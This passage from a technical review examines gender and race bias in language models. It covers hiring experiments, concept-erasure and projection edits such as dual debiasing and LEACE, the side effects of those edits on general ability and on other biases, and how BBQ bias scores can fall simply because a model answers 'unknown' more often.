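Training may be part of the explanation. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found small demographic effects in models trained only to predict text. Models trained further to follow instructions and human preferences were far more sensitive to demographics and favoured female and Black candidates.

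Other hiring studies mostly found a gender gap in the same direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten of thirteen models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Two had no significant gap, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, favoured men by 1.9 points. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences between demographic groups, even though it drew some of its résumés from Karvonen and Marks's dataset, so such gaps evidently depend on the details of the test.

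Gender biases also depend on which decision the model is asked to make. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her. A test that covers only interviews would miss the pay gap, whether it is run before or after editing the model.

### Directions from a separate dataset

Karvonen and Marks computed their race and gender directions from 116 scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues generated with a language model. Each scenario is about a paragraph long and asks for a decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job or approve a loan. Names, pronouns or explicit statements indicate the person's race and gender. The scenarios contain none of the résumés or company descriptions used in the hiring test.

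The researchers set the components along both directions to their neutral midpoints at every layer and token. This requires access to the hidden states, so they could edit only the open models: Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. They could not edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, although the companies that run those models could.

The table shows women's interview rate minus men's, in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. All versions of the model, edited or not, received these instructions. A negative number means that the model favoured men.

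| | Simple prompt | Meta, unedited | Meta, edited | General Motors and high selectivity, unedited | General Motors and high selectivity, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The gender gap shrank in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Gemma-2 with Meta's description, which had almost no gap to begin with. The average size of the gap across all eight fell from 2.9 points to 0.9.

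The edit worked better for race than for gender. With Meta's description, the advantage of Black candidates ranged from 2.1 to 11.6 points before the edit, and no racial gap exceeded 0.6 points afterwards. Across both companies, the edit removed about 94% of the average racial gap and about 69% of the average gender gap. Chance probably accounts for more of the remaining gender gap than of the remaining racial gap, because the gender gaps were smaller before the edit.

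Karvonen and Marks report that bias was always below 2.5% after the edit. This is true of the averages, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Meta's description, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one anti-bias instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. Its average gender gap, ignoring direction, was 2.6 points before the edit and 2.3 after. Each interview rate comes from only about 222 decisions, so one decision moves it by almost half a point, and some of this variation is noise. An employer would use one particular prompt, however, and would need to test it.

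The edit can also change how strict a model is with all candidates. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias cannot fully explain this rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. The average rate for Black candidates, the group favoured before the edit, also rose, from 58.6% to about 67%, and the other racial group ended up at about the same rate.

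These results are still the strongest evidence that a linear edit can generalise. The directions came from short invented scenarios and worked on long real résumés, across two companies and four models. But the test covered only one sector and one kind of decision, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, which could matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements, and suggests that such wording may affect which gender a model favours.

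### A race edit that transferred poorly

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a related method. They studied only race, in two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit university applicants or hire job applicants, based on a short profile and a name that suggested the applicant's race.

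Instructing Gemma in the prompt not to discriminate more than doubled its bias score for hiring. Several other fairness instructions made Gemma reject every applicant, and most of them made LLaMA accept nearly everyone.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry the race a model infers from a name. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which works as follows:

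1. Run the model on two applicants, a target and a source, and take the hidden state of the last token at one layer. Call these h_t and h_s.
2. Replace the target's component in a candidate subspace with the source's component: h_t' = h_t − P h_t + P h_s, where P projects onto the subspace.
3. Adjust the subspace until the model makes the decision it would have made if the target applicant had the source applicant's name.

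This procedure selects directions by their effect on the decision, unlike a difference between means. In Gemma, the swap produced the intended decision in up to 85% of cases. The subspace was large, spanning 500 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions.

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan either replaced every applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races or removed it by projection. Their bias score, which ranges from 0 (no variation) to 50, measures how much decisions vary when only the applicant's race changes. A model that rejects everyone also scores 0, so the table includes overall acceptance rates. In the last three rows, the subspace comes from the original admissions prompts.

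| Test of Gemma 2B | Bias score: unedited | Averaged | Projected out | Acceptance (%): unedited | Averaged | Projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 55 | 60 | 63 |
| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 64 | 67 | 0 |
| Transfer to hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 66 | 70 | 10 |
| Transfer to profiles written as lists | 9.5 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Transfer to profiles that state race | 22.3 | 4.8 | 28.9 | 54 | 74 | 52 |

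Averaging the race subspace reduced bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The admissions subspace worked well on hiring decisions, but it failed when the same profile appeared as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. In that case, the bias score fell only because the model now rejected almost everyone. For profiles that stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire hidden state worked about as well as averaging the race subspace, so the improvement was not specific to that subspace. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

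Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and chose a separate source for their directions partly to test whether they would transfer better. The directions did transfer better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, averaged over all tokens and removed one direction per attribute. The other study fitted a 500-dimensional subspace to the last token before the answer. That subspace may have transferred poorly because it could include more features of a particular prompt, but neither study tested this.

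### Cues that hint at gender

A résumé without names or pronouns can still contain clues to a person's identity. Karvonen and Marks tested this for race by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, suggested a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory suggested a White one. Two of the four open models, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small, favoured Howard and Morehouse by 7.6 points. After the edit, both favoured Georgetown and Emory instead, Gemma by 2.1 points and Mistral by 1.0.

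So a direction found without using colleges removed most of the bias that colleges triggered. This suggests that the models represent race in much the same way whether they infer it from a college or get it more directly. The researchers did not test gender this way, for example with women's colleges, so it is unknown whether the gender direction would work as well.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied indirect cues to gender. They wrote pairs of conversations that matched except that one contained cues associated with a demographic group, such as hobbies, food or cultural references. Neither conversation named the group. At the end, the user asked for five film recommendations, and GPT-4o labelled whether each film fit a stereotype of the group.

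For each pair, Yan and colleagues subtracted the last hidden state of the neutral conversation from that of the conversation with gender cues. When the cues suggested a woman, the size of this difference correlated fairly well with the shift towards stereotypically female films in three of the five models (0.66 to 0.69). The correlation was weak in a fourth model, and the fifth model's shift was too small to measure. A correlation does not show that the difference causes the shift, so they also averaged the differences into a direction and projected it out of three of the models as those models generated text.

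This reduced the influence of demographic cues for some models and attributes. Asking the model to ignore demographics was often less effective and occasionally increased stereotyping. But when a conversation contained cues to two attributes, such as gender and age, removing the influence of just one worked only in some cases.

These directions came from the indirect cues themselves, which makes the task easier than the one Karvonen and Marks set. A developer would need to know in advance which kinds of cues matter. That is difficult when a model's answers do not reveal its inferences. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' answers did not acknowledge that they had been adapted to a user's presumed identity.

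A gender direction may even fail to reflect gender that the text states. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch version of BERT and found a direction that separated clearly female words from clearly male ones. They measured where job words fell along this direction in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The hidden state for "plumber" often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun.

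The model may still store the plumber's gender in the hidden state for "zij", or along another direction. Editing the measured direction would then change the stereotype attached to "plumber" but leave the stated gender available to later layers. This result comes from one model in one language, and larger models may combine a pronoun and a job more reliably.

### Writing style

The way users write can affect the answers they receive. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One used more of the features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and "we" instead of "I". The other was more direct, a style more common among men. Many people do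 not fit these patterns, but a model's response to a style affects anyone who uses it.

The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. Replies to the style more common among women generally had shorter words and a lower reading level, although the pattern was weaker in Mistral and mostly absent for resignation letters. GPT-4's replies to emails and job applications were also less formal.

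Van Koevering and Field then asked GPT-4 to sign each document with a common female or male name, to compare style with an explicit cue. The table shows the results for job applications.

| Style of the request | Name | Average word length (letters) | US school grade level | Reading ease (higher is easier) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common among women | Female | 5.26 | 13.35 | 34.2 | 281 |
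| More common among women | Male | 5.27 | 13.21 | 34.4 | 287 |
| More common among men | Female | 5.38 | 13.72 | 31.0 | 285 |
| More common among men | Male | 5.43 | 13.73 | 30.4 | 283 |

The name had no significant effect on any measure. Style did, but the differences were small, at less than half a school grade and about a tenth of a letter per word. The study also describes the replies as shorter, but in the main experiment the word count fell significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

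The effect may have other explanations. Human raters found the hedged requests less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 against 4.33 on a five-point scale), so the models may have reacted partly to unnatural prompts. The models may also have matched the user's tone. Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply. This rules out simple copying as a full explanation, but it does not show that the models associated the style with women.

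Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified which of the two writing styles a prompt used with 98.8% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. Both probes did best at the fifth of 28 layers. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the probes used an average over all the tokens in a prompt, and style affects most of those tokens while a name occupies only one or two.

According to the study's abstract, style and names share the same representational space, but the analysis places them in largely orthogonal subspaces (at right angles to each other) within the same layer. If that is correct, a direction built from names or pronouns would miss the bias that style triggers.

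The reason is geometric. Let d be the difference between the average hidden states for the two styles, and let u be a gender direction of length one built from names. Projecting out u changes the difference to

d' = d − (d·u)u, with length ‖d'‖ = ‖d‖√(1 − c²)

where c is the cosine of the angle between d and u. If they are at right angles, c is 0 and the edit leaves the whole difference between the styles. If c is 0.2, 98% of its length remains, and if c is 0.5, 87% remains. Later layers could still use this difference to write simpler replies.

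The experiment with names supports the same conclusion. A female or male name did not change the replies, so removing only the information that comes from the name should not change them either. Erasure could still change the replies if the model inferred gender from writing style and stored it along the same direction, as seems to happen with race inferred from colleges.

Van Koevering and Field tested steering rather than erasure, adding a style vector to the hidden states at layer 5. A moderate push towards the hedged style produced more hedging, but an equal push the other way damaged the text's structure, and stronger pushes in either direction produced repeated words. They concluded that the model's representation of style is entangled with features it needs for coherent writing. Erasure might cause less damage than adding a large vector, but it could also stop the model from adjusting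 its tone when the user wants it to.

A hiring or writing tool could therefore pass a test that swaps names and still treat users differently because of how they write. Simai and colleagues warn more generally that too little erasure can give "a false sense of protection".

### Traits and roles in stories

The words a model chooses to describe people are harder to test than a yes-or-no decision. For *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) used five models to generate 148,082 short children's stories. Some prompts contained only a request for a simple story, while others included one or more attributes, mostly personality traits that psychologists have linked to stereotypes of women or men, such as caring or aggressiveness.

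They counted gendered words, including names, and calculated

gap = male share − female share

for each story. With no trait in the prompt, GPT-4o's average gap was 0.43, which means that about 72% of the gendered words were male. Prompts with one trait stereotyped as female lowered the male share to about 61%, and prompts with one trait stereotyped as male raised it to about 76%. Three of the other four models followed the same pattern. The exception was the smallest, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had almost no gap without a trait and also wrote the lowest-quality stories.

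Two traits stereotyped as female generally moved the stories further towards female words than one did, while pairing a trait stereotyped as female with one stereotyped as male roughly cancelled the effect. Larger models followed the stereotypes more closely. Across all five models, stories moved in the direction predicted by the psychological research 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

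The count does not show who has the trait. A story about aggression could contain many male words because a boy is the bully or because he is the victim. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results show that a trait changes how much of a story is about women or men, but they do not show how the story portrays them.

Masoudian and colleagues did not test erasure or any other way of reducing the bias. The erasure experiments described so far measured mainly pronouns, job titles, classifications and yes-or-no decisions, and none measured the traits or roles of story characters. Whether projection would help is therefore an open question.

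Concept erasure may well succeed only partly. Even if an edit completely removed the link between traits and gender, so that stories about caring and aggressive characters had the same share of male words, that share could still be 72%. The edit would also have to preserve each character's factual gender throughout the story.

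## What else does the projection change?

Projecting out gender usually also weakens the model's use of gender stated in the text, and the main attempt to prevent this has only partly succeeded. General ability declines negligibly in some models and noticeably in others. Side effects on other kinds of bias are harder to judge, because the broadest study of them tested a weak form of erasure.

### Why stereotype and fact share a direction

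Language models learn from text in which both "mother" and "nurse" often come before "she", so the hidden states for both words end up on the female side of the gender direction. Suppose the components along that direction are 5 for "mother", 2 for "nurse", −2 for "plumber" and −5 for "father". Ablation sets all four to zero. A linear edit that only shrinks the components multiplies them all by the same factor, so reducing "nurse" from 2 to 0.2 also reduces "mother" from 5 to 0.5.

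A model that loses both kinds of information may continue "The mother said that" with "he". A chatbot may stop using the pronouns that a user has asked for. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, add that a model needs factual gender to name the first woman who won a Nobel Prize. Factual gender matters even more in languages such as German, Czech and Russian, which mark gender on many words. "The doctor" becomes "die Ärztin" for a woman and "der Arzt" for a man, so a translator has to keep track of the doctor's gender.

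An edit can separate fact from stereotype only if the two also differ along other directions. Dual debiasing relies on such differences, and so does SPLICE, the projection that Holstege and colleagues designed to protect chosen information.

### Dual debiasing

Limisiewicz and colleagues extended DAMA, their earlier method for editing a model's feed-forward weights. The new version, 2DAMA, works as follows:

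1. Put 219 professions that have no factual gender, such as "salesperson", into 11 sentence openings such as "The salesperson laughed because". Do the same with 13 pairs of words that state a gender, such as "king" and "queen".
2. For each prompt, find the feed-forward output that would make the model continue with a particular pronoun.
3. Measure how the block's normal outputs vary with these targets, separately for the professions and the gendered words, and split the result into perpendicular dimensions.
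4. Keep a dimension if its link to stereotypes, divided by its link to factual gender, is below a threshold t. Erase the others with the LEACE formula.

With t = 0.05, a dimension is kept only if its link to stereotypes is less than a twentieth as strong as its link to factual gender.

In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while stereotypes were spread over hundreds. In each of the 12 edited layers, the method kept 12 to 22 dimensions and erased 304 to 782. This removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

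The table shows the effect on pronouns, using the same coefficients as the DAMA experiments.

| | Stereotype effect: original | LEACE, no protection | Dual debiasing | Factual effect: original | LEACE, no protection | Dual debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

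Dual debiasing kept 60% to 64% of the factual effect, compared with 47% to 55% for the version that doesn't protect factual gender. But it also left about half of the stereotype effect. In Llama 3 8B, protecting factual gender restored 0.052 of the factual effect and 0.056 of the stereotype effect, so for that model dual debiasing was just a weaker edit. The results were better in Llama 2 13B, where protection restored 0.047 of the factual effect and 0.021 of the stereotype effect.

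Removing 99% of a covariance only halved the stereotype effect in Llama 2 13B. One likely reason is that the edit changes only the feed-forward blocks in fewer than a third of the layers, so stereotypes can still reach the output through the attention blocks and the unedited layers.

*Dual Debiasing* includes a theorem that erasing the stereotype signal leaves the covariance with factual gender unchanged if the two signals lie in perpendicular parts of the space and are independent of each other once the hidden state is known. Limisiewicz and colleagues concede that real models are unlikely to meet the second condition. They suspect that models learn the overlap from their training text, which often doesn't clearly separate fact from stereotype.

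### Translation into German and Czech

The same researchers edited ALMA-R 13B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for translation. They tested it on WinoMT, a set of English sentences about workers, by checking whether each translation gave the worker the correct grammatical gender. In the table, the stereotype gap is the model's score when the worker's gender fits the stereotype for the job minus its score when the gender goes against it. The male advantage is the model's score for men minus its score for women.

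| | German: stereotype gap | German: male advantage | Czech: stereotype gap | Czech: male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| LEACE, no protection | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Dual debiasing, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Dual debiasing, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Erasure without protection narrowed the stereotype gap in both languages but made the model much worse at translating women's jobs than men's, especially in Czech. This is plausibly because a model with less access to stated gender defaults to masculine forms, which are more common in text. If so, erasure reduced the bias toward stereotypes but increased the bias toward masculine forms.

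Protecting factual gender helped, but no single threshold suited both languages. With t = 1, the male advantage in Czech fell to 7.2, still above the original 2.1, while in German the advantage shifted to women, at 10.1. An edit fitted only on English, German and Czech prompts also affected Russian, where the stereotype gap fell from 10.2 to 1.3 but the male advantage rose from 25.7 to 33.4.

With t = 0.05, translations into English, which rarely require a choice of grammatical gender, lost only 0.1 points on COMET, an automatic quality score. Translations from English into German lost 1.6 points, and those into Czech lost 1.2. Some of this loss may be an artefact, since a test set that mentions more men than women would favour a biased model.

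### Costs to general ability

Karvonen and Marks tested how their hiring edit affected performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. The edit removed both a race direction and a gender direction at every layer, so removing gender alone may reduce performance less.

| | Points lost on MMLU | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
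| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

A loss of 0.1 points hardly matters, but a loss of 3.7 points is large enough to matter. In the simple hiring test, where the models had little bias to correct, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points. Neither result shows whether the models retained factual information about gender, because few exam questions and no hiring decisions depend on matching "she" to "mother".

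These figures are for affine concept editing. Plain ablation, which sets the gender component to zero, disabled the Gemma-3 models. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) explain in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that typical hidden states are often far from the origin, so zero is not a neutral value. The damage from zeroing therefore depends on how far the averages for women and men are from zero, and that distance may have nothing to do with gender.

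Dual debiasing also slightly reduced performance. The three Llama models lost between 0.5 and 3.6 points on ARC, a test of school science questions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.3 to 23.7 in Llama 2 7B but hardly changed in the 13B model.

Linear erasure does little damage to embeddings, partly because it removes so little gender information. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared erasure methods on GloVe word embeddings and tested how well similarities between embeddings matched human judgments. The score was 0.70 before erasure and 0.69 after LEACE, but a probe could still tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 96.3% accuracy. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced the probe's accuracy to near chance, but they also lowered the similarity score to between 0.56 and 0.58.

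### The No Free Lunch study

Removing one bias could also make others worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested this on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from seven model families. They used four techniques:

- **One-layer projection** subtracts the component along a bias direction at the second-to-last layer.
- **Five-layer projection** does the same at each of the last five layers.
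- **Prompting** adds an instruction, such as to treat all genders equally, with examples of unbiased statements.
- **BiasEdit** trains small networks to change the weights of the second-to-last layer, so that the model gives stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equal probability.

The researchers ran 160 experiments, using each technique to target gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn. They then tested every edited model on all four kinds of bias. The resulting 640 evaluations included 160 of the targeted bias and 480 of the others.

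All the tests came from StereoSet. Let S be the stereotype score, which is 50 when a model has no preference, and let L be the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to the meaningless one. The main outcome combines the two:

combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A coherent model with no preference for stereotypes would have a combined score of 100. The score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the 160 cases, but worsened significantly for the other biases in 31.5% of the 480 evaluations.

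The combined score can fall even when bias decreases. If an edit lowers S from 60 to 55, which reduces stereotyping, but also lowers L from 90 to 75, the combined score falls from 72 to 67.5. In the study, coherence (L) fell on average in seven of the ten models, and the drops were generally larger in the smaller ones. Targeting profession lowered the combined score for profession by an average of 3.16 points.

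Comparing 20.6% with 31.5% also exaggerates the harm, because the first is the share of evaluations that improved and the second is the share that worsened. A fair comparison would need both shares for the targeted bias and for the other biases.

The stereotype score on its own gives a clearer picture of whether each technique worked on its target:

| Technique | Runs in which the target's stereotype score fell (%) | Number of runs |
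|---|---|---|
| One-layer projection | 35.0 | 14 of 40 |
| Five-layer projection | 42.5 | 17 of 40 |
| Prompting | 45.0 | 18 of 40 |
| BiasEdit | 72.5 | 29 of 40 |

An edit that moved the scores at random would lower about half of them, so neither projection did better than chance. BiasEdit did, but it had the advantage of being trained on examples from StereoSet, the benchmark used to measure the results. It also had by far the widest range of outcomes.

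These rates pool gender with race, religion and profession, and only 10 of the 40 runs for each technique targeted gender. According to Chand, Baca and Ferrara's journal version (2026), the largest increase in an untargeted stereotype score was 23 points, on religion in a model edited for race. The religion test had only 78 items, compared with 242 for gender, so a 23-point increase means the model's preference changed on about 18 sentences.

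### Overlapping concepts or a poor direction?

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap in how a model stores gender, race and religion. In their view, editing one concept disturbs the others because the training text constantly connects them. For example, writing about religion often also discusses gender roles and ethnicity.

The bias directions may well overlap, but that does not explain why the projections failed to reduce the biases they targeted. Removing the gender direction should still reduce gender bias, even if that direction partly coincided with the religion direction. The failure suggests a problem with the direction itself or with where the researchers applied the projection.

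The direction may not represent the concept accurately. Chand and colleagues computed it from a small set of short phrases, such as "He is" and "She is" for gender and "Black person" and "White person" for race. These phrases contain little context, and "black" and "white" are also colours. The researchers used hidden states from the final layer but also applied the direction at other layers, where the same concept may have a different direction.

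They then ran a principal component analysis on the differences between the paired phrases. This analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs, which can remove what the pairs share. Suppose two pairs have differences of (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first entry is gender. Subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first principal component lies along the second entry and misses gender. In describing their method, they do not mention skipping this step.

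Even a good direction might not have helped much at the second-to-last layer, where the model has already combined a person's gender with the rest of the sentence. Removing a "he"/"she" direction there can change the probabilities of pronouns, but it may have little effect on how likely the model is to describe a character as caring or ambitious. Karvonen and Marks instead averaged over all the tokens in paragraph-long scenarios, found a separate direction for each layer and edited every layer. Their edit reduced bias in hiring decisions, and two of their four models lost half a point or less on MMLU. But their models were also larger, and they did not measure effects on religion, age or other attributes.

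Slight overlap between the gender and religion directions also does little harm, because removing the gender direction barely shortens a religion direction that is nearly at right angles to it. A poorly estimated gender direction could do much more harm, since it could point mostly at something other than gender.

Debiasing methods that don't estimate a direction can also have side effects. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to prefer the correct answers to BBQ questions about gender. Overall accuracy improved on most attributes. But on questions where the correct answer was "unknown", accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and accuracy on sexual orientation and disability also fell. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues found that training on text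 edited to remove stereotypes about one group could increase stereotypes about others, even in unrelated categories.

Overlap could explain these results, but training can also cause side effects in other ways. In half of Paraschou and colleagues' gender questions, the correct answer named a person or group. The training may therefore have made the models more likely to pick a person or group even when the right answer was "unknown".

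The projections more likely failed on their targets because they used a poor direction and applied it too late. Overlap may still account for some of the side effects, but the 31.5% figure doesn't isolate them, because it combines results from projection, prompting and BiasEdit. A better test would estimate directions from many varied sentences at each layer, measure the angles between them, and compare each edit with the removal of a random direction. If overlap is the cause, the side effects should be largest between concepts whose directions are closest.

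## Does a lower benchmark score mean less bias?

A lower benchmark score does not always mean less bias. On BBQ, a question-answering test, a model can improve its score just by choosing "unknown" more often, even if its other answers are as stereotyped as before. Short tests also poorly predict which model will write the least biased stories or teaching texts. Google and Anthropic have nevertheless both presented a lower BBQ score as an improvement over their earlier models, according to Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) in *Bias in Language Models*.

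### How BBQ counts "unknown"

In BBQ's ambiguous contexts, the correct answer is "unknown". In its disambiguated contexts, an extra sentence supplies the answer. The score for ambiguous contexts is

ambiguous score = (rate of answering) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

The rate of answering is how often the model names a person or group instead of choosing "unknown", and the share counts only those answers. The score runs from −1 to 1, or from −100 to +100 when multiplied by 100.

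Suppose 60% of a model's answers fit the stereotype, so the bracket equals 0.2. If the model answers 90% of the time, it scores 0.18. If an edit makes it answer only 30% of the time, with the same share of stereotyped answers, it scores 0.06, and if it stops answering altogether, it scores zero.

There is a reasonable case for scoring this way, since "unknown" is the right answer in these contexts and a model that guesses less often gives users fewer stereotyped guesses. But the score may improve because the model has become more likely to answer "unknown" in general, even when the text contains the answer.

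The score for disambiguated contexts leaves out the rate of answering:

disambiguated score = 2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1

Choosing "unknown" more often does not automatically pull this score towards zero, so comparing the two scores can reveal what an edit did.

### An edit that mostly made a model answer less

*Beyond Bias Scores*, by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), makes this comparison for five models, using up to 28,824 BBQ questions in 11 categories. The researchers took each model's hidden states for stereotyped answers and for anti-stereotyped answers to the same questions, and used the difference between the averages as the direction v. They then edited every token's hidden state at one layer:

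h' = h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1, the edit is directional ablation. The main experiment used α = 8, which multiplies the component along v by −7 instead of removing it. The direction also represents stereotyped answers rather than gender itself. The experiment therefore does not directly test gender erasure, but any edit evaluated on BBQ could affect the score in the same way.

On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories and the disambiguated score in only 8. The ambiguous score fell by 0.143 on average and the disambiguated score by 0.020. Not all 8 falls were improvements, because some scores started below zero and moved further from it. The disambiguated score came closer to zero in only four categories. The table shows four of the 11 categories, with the share of stereotyped answers calculated from the formula for ambiguous contexts.

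| Category | Ambiguous score | Ambiguous questions answered (%) | Stereotyped share of those answers (%) | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 0.078 → 0.006 | 60.6 → 35.9 | 56 → 51 | −0.021 → −0.028 |
| Race and gender combined | 0.045 → 0.007 | 89.6 → 86.4 | 53 → 50 | 0.009 → −0.002 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 97.9 → 65.2 | 68 → 58 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 84.5 → 48.5 | 54 → 57 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

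Religion is the clearest failure. The model's answers became more stereotyped, yet its ambiguous score improved slightly because it answered far fewer questions.

For gender identity, answering less explains only part of the improvement. If the share of stereotyped answers had stayed at 56%, the lower rate of answering would have reduced the score to about 0.046, but the score fell to 0.006. The share fell too, but that does not prove that the model changed its preference on any question, because the share would also fall if the questions it stopped answering were mostly those it used to answer with a stereotype. Li and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind across the 11 categories.

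In a sample of gender questions, the edit also made the model switch to "unknown" on 27.6% of the ambiguous questions and 32.8% of the disambiguated ones, where "unknown" is wrong. In a separate check at the same edit strength, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.6 to 57.4, and accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions fell from 54.5% to 31.8%.

Li and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test. Across 99 combinations of settings, answering less often accounted for a median of only 4% of the change in how often models gave stereotyped answers, but for more than half of the change in 17% of the combinations. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers determined the model's choice. They normally picked the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, and with this method the edit raised the share of "unknown" answers by 20.2 percentage points on one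 sample of 600 questions. When they used the total log-probability instead, the rise was 2.1 points.

### When preferences do change

The same kind of edit affected Llama-3.2-3B differently. The model's rate of choosing "unknown" rose by less than three points in five of the six categories tested, and its ambiguous score did not fall in any of them. Its disambiguated score fell in all six, so the edit did change which answers the model chose, but the ambiguous score alone would not have shown this.

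The change was too large to count as a correction. On gender identity, the disambiguated score went from 0.130 to −0.264, so a moderate preference for stereotyped answers became a preference for the opposite answers that was about twice as strong. Five of the six categories ended further from zero than they started. Overshooting is unsurprising with α = 8, because the edit then reverses the component instead of removing it.

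Choosing a different direction to remove can reduce the rise in "unknown" answers. Li and colleagues also calculated which small change in the hidden state would most alter the model's preference between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options. They subtracted the part of that change that would affect "unknown" and used the rest as a new direction. On gender questions not used for fitting, removing the original direction from Qwen2.5-7B raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 26.1 points, while removing the new one raised it by 3.0. Changes in preference lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by similar amounts, 14.4 points with the original direction and 11.7 with the new one. Removing the new direction also did much less damage to the model's general ability. The new direction brought no improvement on Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the original one had hardly changed how often the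 model answered "unknown".

This problem affects only tests that offer "unknown" or a similar option as a valid answer. StereoSet's third option is a meaningless sentence, and the edits barely changed how often models chose it.

### Does encoded bias predict expressed bias?

Some researchers score a model's internal vectors instead of its answers, which takes less work. But *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that it is unclear what harm an association between vectors does, whereas a system that misunderstands sentences about women in male-dominated jobs is obviously harmful. Vector scores are useful mainly if they predict what the system does.

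Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that a lower benchmark score usually does not mean less bias in systems that use the embeddings. They measured bias in word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether career words are closer to male words than family words are. They made the embeddings more or less biased by rebalancing the training text or moving the vectors after training. After each change, they trained a new system on the embeddings, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech, and measured how differently it performed across groups.

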